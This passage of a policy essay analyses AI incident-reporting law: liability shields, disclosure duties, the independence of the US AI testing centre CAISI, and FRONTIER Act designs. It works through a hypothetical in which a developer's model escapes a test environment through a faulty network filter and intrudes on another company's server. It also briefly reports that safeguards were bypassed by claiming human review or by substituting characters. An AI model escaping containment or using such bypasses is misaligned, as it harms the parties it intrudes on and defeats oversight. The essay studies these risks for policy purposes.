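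Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would adopt the aviation model more readily. The companies compete hard and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. Airline unions help run some of the FAA's programs, but AI companies have almost no unions. Aviation incidents also stay within one industry, whereas a general-purpose model can cause incidents in banks, hospitals and schools.

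Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI developers than for the thousands of pilots ASRS covers, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be able to guess a developer's identity from the tests it describes. They would remove names from the information that rivals and outside experts receive, while still letting the government know who reported. That might spare a developer some embarrassment, but it would not reduce the company's fear of the government.

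Protecting the report also does little to shield the records behind it. Wei and Heim warn that companies afraid of litigation may deliberately keep less documentation. Since Brook could still obtain the engineer's email and the original logs, Alder can reduce its risk by writing fewer candid emails and keeping shorter logs. Alder would then know less about its own accident when it reported to the institute, even though the report was fully protected.

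McGregor recommends that companies have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. For example, an engineer would be told to test the network filter every day but would not get a memo explaining its last failure. The product would become safer, but an institute that later asked about the cause of the incident would find fewer written records. A minimum standard for record keeping would have to come from a legal duty.

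### What a plain duty produces

The strongest evidence that mandatory reporting falls short comes from companies exploiting gaps in the rules. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers doing this when NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, was unclear about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. The manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave misleading answers and claimed that problems were unrelated to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems NHTSA had raised.

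Data-breach laws had a similar gap. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts in which the hackers had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the gap. That result also supports mandatory reporting, since the improvement came from a better definition of what companies must report, without any legal protection for them.

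A badly designed disclosure duty can discourage companies from looking for dangers. Kolt and colleagues warn that some developers might test less rigorously if they had to disclose the results. Arnold and Llerena explain that if a company must report only what its risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company can report less by doing a poor one. They propose minimum requirements and suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports so that no company suffers for finding a problem early.

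Legal duties to report bring in large numbers of reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers, who have to report, submit about 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the Food and Drug Administration's central database. They also cite research that found identity-theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because companies became more careful. A voluntary system that promises not to punish anyone would have trouble producing a similar drop.

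The detail in a mandatory report depends on what the law asks for. The American state laws require little more than the date and a short summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires much more from developers that sign it. They must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and include the chain of events, the model's role and an analysis of the root cause. They must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, file a final report within 60 days after that, and keep the records for at least five years. A company can still write a guarded root-cause analysis, but it cannot omit one, and the five-year rule limits what it can discard from its files.

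Requiring companies to report near misses is harder. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a duty to report only serious injuries would miss most of what could be learned. Lowering the threshold would overwhelm officials with reports of uncertain value, and they would have few ways to check whether companies had reported every near miss. Wei and Heim found wide agreement among researchers that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

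Governments therefore don't always have to choose between requiring disclosure and protecting it. Across the nine industries, reporting systems meant for learning tend to need the opposite design from those meant to hold companies to account, and few systems do both well. Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems, with a clearly defined duty to report severe incidents and a protected voluntary channel for near misses and test results. Congress can also attach protections to a duty, as it did for reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Kolt and colleagues would combine safe harbors from liability with penalties for careless or deliberate misreporting.

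McGregor proposes that governments start more modestly, with security incidents. Officials already know how to collect information about software flaws, and companies accept that sharing it helps them. Collecting reports that could make powerful companies liable is much harder politically. This approach would be easier to carry out, but it would start with the disclosures that CISA 2015 already protects and delay reporting of the dangers that developers find in their own products.

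### What the public gives up

Companies spend money on safety partly because accidents are expensive. A law that makes accidents less expensive for them gives them less reason to prevent accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose Alder could repair its network filter for $1 million, cutting the chance of an escape from 10% to 1%. If an escape costs Brook $20 million and Alder has to pay, the repair saves Alder an expected $1.8 million and is worth making. If a law excused Alder from paying because it reported the escape, the repair would save it nothing.

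Supporters of protection can answer that the law need not excuse the accident. CISA 2015 and the AI Incident Reporting Act both leave underlying liability in place, so Brook could still sue over the intrusion and Alder would still have a reason to repair the filter. This answers the objection to blanket immunity, but Alder's incentive depends on the chance that Brook finds out. If that chance is only one in four, the repair saves Alder an expected $450,000, which is too little to justify the repair on financial grounds alone.

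A confidential report to an institute leaves those odds unchanged, so Alder would be no more or less careful than if it had stayed silent. If the institute warned Brook, Alder would again have good reason to fix the filter, but also good reason not to report the escape. No protection for the report would resolve that conflict while Brook's claim remains, but a large penalty for concealment could.

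Use limits also have drawbacks, even if companies remain liable. They would block enforcement cases that begin with a company's own admission. Southwest, for example, paid $7.5 million over flights it had partly disclosed itself. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from helping. Arnold and Llerena point out that after the Hugging Face break-in, researchers, critics and employees of rival developers used the published facts to identify many of the most important questions.

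How much accountability the public loses depends on what companies would have done without protection. If a developer would have hidden an event for good, nobody would have punished it anyway, so the public loses little accountability by protecting its report. If the developer would have reported regardless, the public gives up a possible case and gains nothing. Near misses and worrying test results are mostly events that developers would otherwise hide, and they usually have no victim whose claim could suffer. Developers would mostly report incidents that outsiders have already noticed, even without protection. If OpenAI had put its account of the Hugging Face break-in into a report that nobody could use in court, officials would have learned little that OpenAI did not soon publish, and Hugging Face might have lost useful evidence.

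## Can an AI institute accept protected information and stay independent?

An institute that promises secrecy in exchange for reports takes on an obligation to the companies it has to judge. Independence is its freedom to judge, publish and pass on what it learns without needing those companies' consent. That breaks down into four narrower freedoms, and a legal protection can restrict one of them without touching the others:

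- to reach a judgment the company dislikes;
- to publish that judgment;
- to pass what it knows to enforcers and legislators;
- to keep receiving models and reports after it has displeased the company.

Suppose CAISI reads Alder's report on the escape, examines the test environment and concludes that Alder's next model would also escape. Alder would want CAISI to soften that conclusion or, failing that, to keep it from anyone outside CAISI, especially prosecutors and congressional committees. If CAISI publishes it anyway, Alder can decline to send CAISI its next model.

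### What each protection costs an institute

| Protection | Freedom it restricts | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty waiver | None directly, but passing a report to the enforcer achieves less | Judging, publishing, telling legislators |
| Use limit | Passing information to enforcers, who may read it but cannot act on it | Judging, publishing, telling legislators |
| Liability shield | None | All four |
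| Disclosure exemption | Publishing, if the law orders officials to withhold | Judging, passing information on inside government |
| No-waiver-of-privilege rule | None directly, though officials may hesitate to quote a privileged document | Judging, passing on other facts |
| Antitrust exemption | None | All four |

A liability shield and an antitrust exemption do not limit an institute's independence, because they restrain only private plaintiffs and antitrust enforcers. A disclosure exemption can limit it a great deal, depending on its wording. If the exemption covers only what Alder submits, CAISI can run its own tests and publish the results. If it also covers what CAISI derives from the submission, CAISI may have to keep its own tests secret, since it would not have known to run them without Alder's report.

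The FAA's rule for pilots also covers information derived from their reports, which strengthens its limit on use. The same coverage in a secrecy rule would prevent the institute from discussing its own work. Legislators would do better to include derived information in the use limit but not in the disclosure exemption.

A FOIA exemption does not keep a file from Congress, so a committee could ask CAISI for Alder's report even if a journalist could not get it. Committees may well ask, since Lau and colleagues report that Democrats have signaled they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

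None of the protections in the table guarantees an institute continued access. A developer that shares voluntarily can stop, and its agreement with the institute determines how easily.

### What is public about the agreements

NIST disclosed some terms when it announced the new and renegotiated agreements in May 2026. CAISI may test models before and after release, and developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts.

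NIST did not say in that announcement who may review a draft before CAISI publishes it, whether a developer can veto publication, who owns the results, or how either side can leave.

According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs", or memorandums of understanding. Governments often use MOUs for arrangements they do not expect a court to enforce. If these MOUs are unenforceable, a developer could stop sending models without breaking a binding promise. The parties rewrote the 2024 terms in less than two years to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan.

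Ownership matters because Exemption 4 may not cover CAISI's own test results. If an agreement made the results Alder's confidential property, Alder would have a stronger argument for keeping them from a journalist. CAISI would also need Alder's permission to publish its findings.

CAISI can do useful work without publishing. SecureWorld reports that CAISI tested Anthropic's models and found that a user could get past the safeguards by claiming that a human had reviewed the request or by substituting characters in the text, and that Anthropic fixed both problems. But when only the developer receives the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether it acted on them.

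NIST's page for CAISI currently features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with weights that anyone can download. CAISI needed no permission to test the model and had no access to lose by criticizing it. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill will find it easiest to publish about companies it does not depend on. This one example does not prove that CAISI holds back when it writes about its partners, though, because assessing foreign rivals' models is one of its assigned tasks.

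In Britain, too, a developer can withdraw by not sending the institute its next model. An agreement could give the developer a say over what the institute chooses to publish, but not over what the Information Commissioner orders it to release.

The FRONTIER Act has a more detailed process for reviewing publications, though it applies to private auditors and not to an institute. The U.S. House text would require an auditor to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The developer would have to publish the report within 30 days. It could redact only what it reasonably needed to, for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, and would have to describe and justify its redactions. If a federal or participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would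 rule on it within another 30 days. An institute could adopt a similar process that lets developers object to particular passages without giving them the final word.

The bill does less to protect auditors' access. A developer would have to open its records to its auditor, but it could choose which licensed auditor to hire, so an auditor that wrote a harsh report might lose the next contract. The sponsors seem to have anticipated this, because the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how independent the auditors are from the industry.

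### Pressure from the government itself

CAISI also has to withstand pressure from its own government. In 2026 it appointed Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as its director. SecureWorld reports that he was out of the job four days later, after White House officials raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

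A director's ties to a former employer are a legitimate concern when the institute tests that company's models, although Burns had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. The timing suggests that the government's dispute with Anthropic also contributed to his removal. An institute whose director can be removed this quickly may hesitate to publish findings the White House dislikes, including ones that favor a company. SecureWorld also notes that the center lacks permanent legal standing.

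Some of CAISI's other duties could discourage it from criticizing American developers. NIST directs it to help secure American dominance of international standards and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. If CAISI published evidence that an American model was dangerous, foreign regulators could cite it. Protecting developers' reports would not ease this conflict, but Congress could assign model evaluation and the defense of American industry abroad to different offices.

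### Should the body that receives reports also enforce the law?

Neither institute enforces the law, but CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls on Anthropic's models. A developer deciding whether to share information with CAISI would want to know who else in the department could see it.

The FRONTIER Act would bring the two roles closer together. The new Under Secretary would receive incident reports, license auditors, revoke their licenses and write the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. The Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the Under Secretary before halting a model but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary, so Alder would have little reason to believe that a report to the Under Secretary would be kept from the Secretary.

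**The case for separation.** People tell more to a body that cannot punish them, as pilots did when NASA took over collecting their safety reports from the FAA. Separation may also improve the receiver's judgment, because an official who can act on a danger may be blamed for not acting, and so has a reason to play the danger down. The FAA inspector in the Southwest case had a similar motive. CAISI's testers would not face that blame, since they have no power to stop a model. They could also talk more openly with Alder's engineers if a passing remark could not lead to an enforcement order.

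There are two arguments against strictly separating CAISI from enforcers. Suppose Alder's report mentions a second test environment that is still running with the same faulty filter. CAISI could ask Alder to shut it down but could not require it, and under a strict secrecy rule, an official with the power to do so might never find out. Also, few government employees can judge whether a model is likely to escape, so an enforcer would probably ask CAISI's staff for advice, which would weaken the separation in the cases that matter most.

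Much of this disagreement depends on whether the government can stop a danger without punishing the company that reported it, and the law can allow that. Just as NASA passes on accident reports, an institute could be required to pass on reports of imminent danger, but to an official who may order a halt and may not use the report to impose a fine. The AI Incident Reporting Act's exception for public safety risks takes a similar approach.

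A halt can still cost a developer more than a fine, as Anthropic found, but the FRONTIER Act would make halts more predictable. The Secretary would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes in June. A provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. A developer that asked for a hearing within 10 days would get a decision within 30 more days, and the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show adequate evidence for it. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk in any other way.

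The bill would not remove the fear entirely. The Secretary could skip the notice if the danger was too urgent, and courts generally could not review an order during the provisional stage. An administration might also justify a restriction on other grounds, such as export control, and argue that the bill's procedure did not apply.

### Anonymity with a handful of developers

Anonymity would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots in ASRS, because there are far fewer developers than pilots. The FRONTIER Act would focus on what its cosponsor Scott Franklin called a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance. The bill would also require the government to publish a list of large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Anyone trying to identify the source of an anonymous report could start with that list.

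Suppose the list has ten names, and CAISI publishes an anonymized account of a model that escaped through a network filter during a coding test in August. If only three of the ten were testing an unreleased model that month, and one of those three has said publicly that its test computers have no network connection, two candidates remain. Brook's staff would not need the list, because they could recognize their own server in the account.

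Publishing only totals does not solve the problem. If the annual report to Congress counted three losses of control and newspapers had already covered two, rivals and journalists would know that a third had been kept from the public, either by another developer or by one of the same companies. Every developer on the list might then face questions about an incident that only one of them had.

Wei and Heim distinguish open, confidential and anonymous reporting by who has access to the reporter's identity. Institutes can realistically offer developers confidentiality, meaning officials know the developer's name and promise not to reveal it. Pilots who report to NASA get stronger protection, because NASA keeps no names it could hand over. CAISI would still have Alder's name in its files if a committee subpoenaed them or a new administration decided not to keep the promise.

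Removing names from those files would also leave CAISI unable to tell whether one developer had reported the same failure three times or three developers had each reported it once. A file without names would have hidden Southwest's repeated violations.

An institute can better protect a reporting company's anonymity by publishing the flaw and leaving out the incident. CAISI could warn every developer that a certain kind of filter fails under certain conditions, and explain the repair, without mentioning an escape, a date or a victim. Other developers need little else to protect themselves. CAISI could also wait until several companies had reported similar problems, but the others would remain exposed in the meantime.

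There are more employees than companies, but anonymity may not protect employees much either. If CAISI passed on a warning about the filter, the manager who received the engineer's email would probably guess that the engineer was the source.

An institute that takes reports from more kinds of people also depends less on any one company. Wei and Heim report that the FAA has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers. In the FAA's records of aircraft striking wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that had also come from other sources. If Alder stopped cooperating with CAISI after a critical publication, CAISI could still hear from Brook and from Alder's customers and staff. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public submit confidential reports, although the Under Secretary would only be required to review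 those from developers.

### Five designs tested on Alder

On the earlier figures, Alder's expected loss is $5 million if it stays silent, but it loses $20 million if it files a report that reaches Brook. The designs below change how much a report costs Alder and differ in what they let the institute do.

**A separate receiver.** Alder reports to an institute that cannot punish it and keeps its name secret, which deals with the fear of enforcers. The institute warns other developers about the filter, which makes them safer. Reporting leaves Alder no worse off than staying silent, so Alder would have to report out of a sense of responsibility. But if the institute has a policy of warning victims, Alder has a strong reason to keep quiet, so the institute has to choose between telling Brook and hearing from Alder.

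**A use limit with an exception for independently found facts.** Two months after Alder reports, Brook's staff notice traces of the intrusion and complain to the police. The evidence Brook gives them counts as independent. Investigators then ask Alder for its emails about the filter, and Alder objects that they got the idea to request them from its report.

The outcome would depend on who has to prove where the idea came from. If Alder does, it would need to see the investigators' files, and the protection would be worth little. If the government does, agencies would have to record who read the report and when, and keep investigators away from it. CAISI's practice of inviting evaluators from across government makes this separation harder, because evaluators from an enforcement agency take what they learn back to that agency.

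Once the institute has published an account of the escape, investigators can also get around the use limit by saying that they read about it there. The legislature could extend the limit to the published account, or the institute could publish only technical lessons. Apart from this problem, the design leaves the institute free to judge and publish without disadvantaging Brook.

If secrecy expires, the institute keeps Alder's report secret for 60 days while Alder repairs its filters, then informs Brook, and may publish the whole file after two years. The institute doesn't need Alder's consent for either step. But Alder knows from the start that Brook will find out, so it will probably not report.

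Confidentiality that expires suits test results better, since they usually involve no victim. A developer loses little when the public learns the weaknesses of a model it replaced two years ago. The institute would still have to keep some details secret permanently, such as instructions that could help someone build a weapon.

Because of *Monsanto*, the government should announce the expiry date before developers submit anything. It also has to consider the deadline for lawsuits. If Brook had two years from the intrusion to sue and the institute kept the secret for three, Brook would lose its claim before learning it had one. The legislature could avoid this by counting the two years from when the victim finds out.

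**A duty with a shield.** Alder has to report within a fixed time, nobody may use the report against it, and it faces a fine if it hides the incident. Let *V* be Brook's claim, *p* the chance that Brook finds out unaided, and *F* the fine. Silence costs Alder *p*(*V* + *F*). If the institute always warns victims, reporting costs *V*. Reporting is therefore cheaper when

*F* > *V*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

With a one-in-four chance of discovery, this gives the $60 million in the earlier example. If the chance is one in ten, the fine has to exceed $180 million, so the incidents that are easiest to hide need the largest fines. The maximum fine would reach $60 million once a report was 30 days late under the AI Incident Reporting Act, or 60 days late under the FRONTIER Act. Developers would take into account that courts could impose less.

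If the fine for not reporting is large enough, the institute can warn Brook and still expect Alder's report. A duty to report also protects the institute's access, because Alder cannot stop reporting when it dislikes something the institute has published. But the institute would need to keep some distance from enforcement. If its staff had to spot missing reports and accuse developers of withholding them, developers would become more guarded about what they still share by choice, including near misses and unreleased models.

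**Loss of protection for late or false reports.** Suppose Alder, a developer, waits for its lawyers' memorandum and files its report on the twelfth day, when the limit is seven. If late reports lose every protection, a developer that misses the deadline has a reason never to report. The FAA avoids this problem with pilots. A pilot who files late loses the penalty waiver but keeps the limit on how the report can be used. Alder could similarly pay a fine for the delay while its report stayed out of court.

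A company that misstates the facts, as Southwest did about grounding its aircraft, should lose its protection. Omissions are a harder case. If Alder writes that nobody had noticed the gap before the escape, the engineer's email shows that the statement is false, but if Alder leaves the email out of its report, it has said nothing untrue. A rule against misleading omissions might get the email disclosed, but a vague rule would lead lawyers to cut every report to the minimum. Letting developers correct a report within a few weeks without losing protection would reduce that risk.

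The FRONTIER Act would prohibit knowingly false statements in the reports that developers publish when they release a model. This ban would not cover confidential incident reports, although general laws against lying to federal officials might apply to them.

Someone would also have to decide whether a report was false. If the institute decided, it could remove a company's protection, and Alder would start treating questions from the institute's testers as accusations. If a court decided, the institute would have to hand over the report and explain what was wrong with it, so the secrecy rule would need an exception to allow this.
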